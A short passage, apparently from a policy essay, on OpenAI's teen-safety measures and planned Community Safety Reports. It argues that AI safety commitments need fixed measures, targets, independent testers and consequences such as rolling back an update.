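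On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its age estimates and would tell parents if it paused a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. It also plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Regular reporting dates are useful, but OpenAI will write the reports itself and can choose what to measure after seeing the results.

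A stronger commitment would state the measure, the target, the tester and the consequence of missing the target. For the invented assistant, the company could promise that 95% of replies in a crisis will direct the user to help, and that it will restore the previous version if an outside tester finds fewer. The tester should check this after every major update, because the hotlines disappeared so quickly from ChatGPT's replies about depression. Reminders for adults could wait six months for a user survey. A law on companion personas could expire after three years unless legislators renewed it, giving them a reason to fund the research in the meantime.
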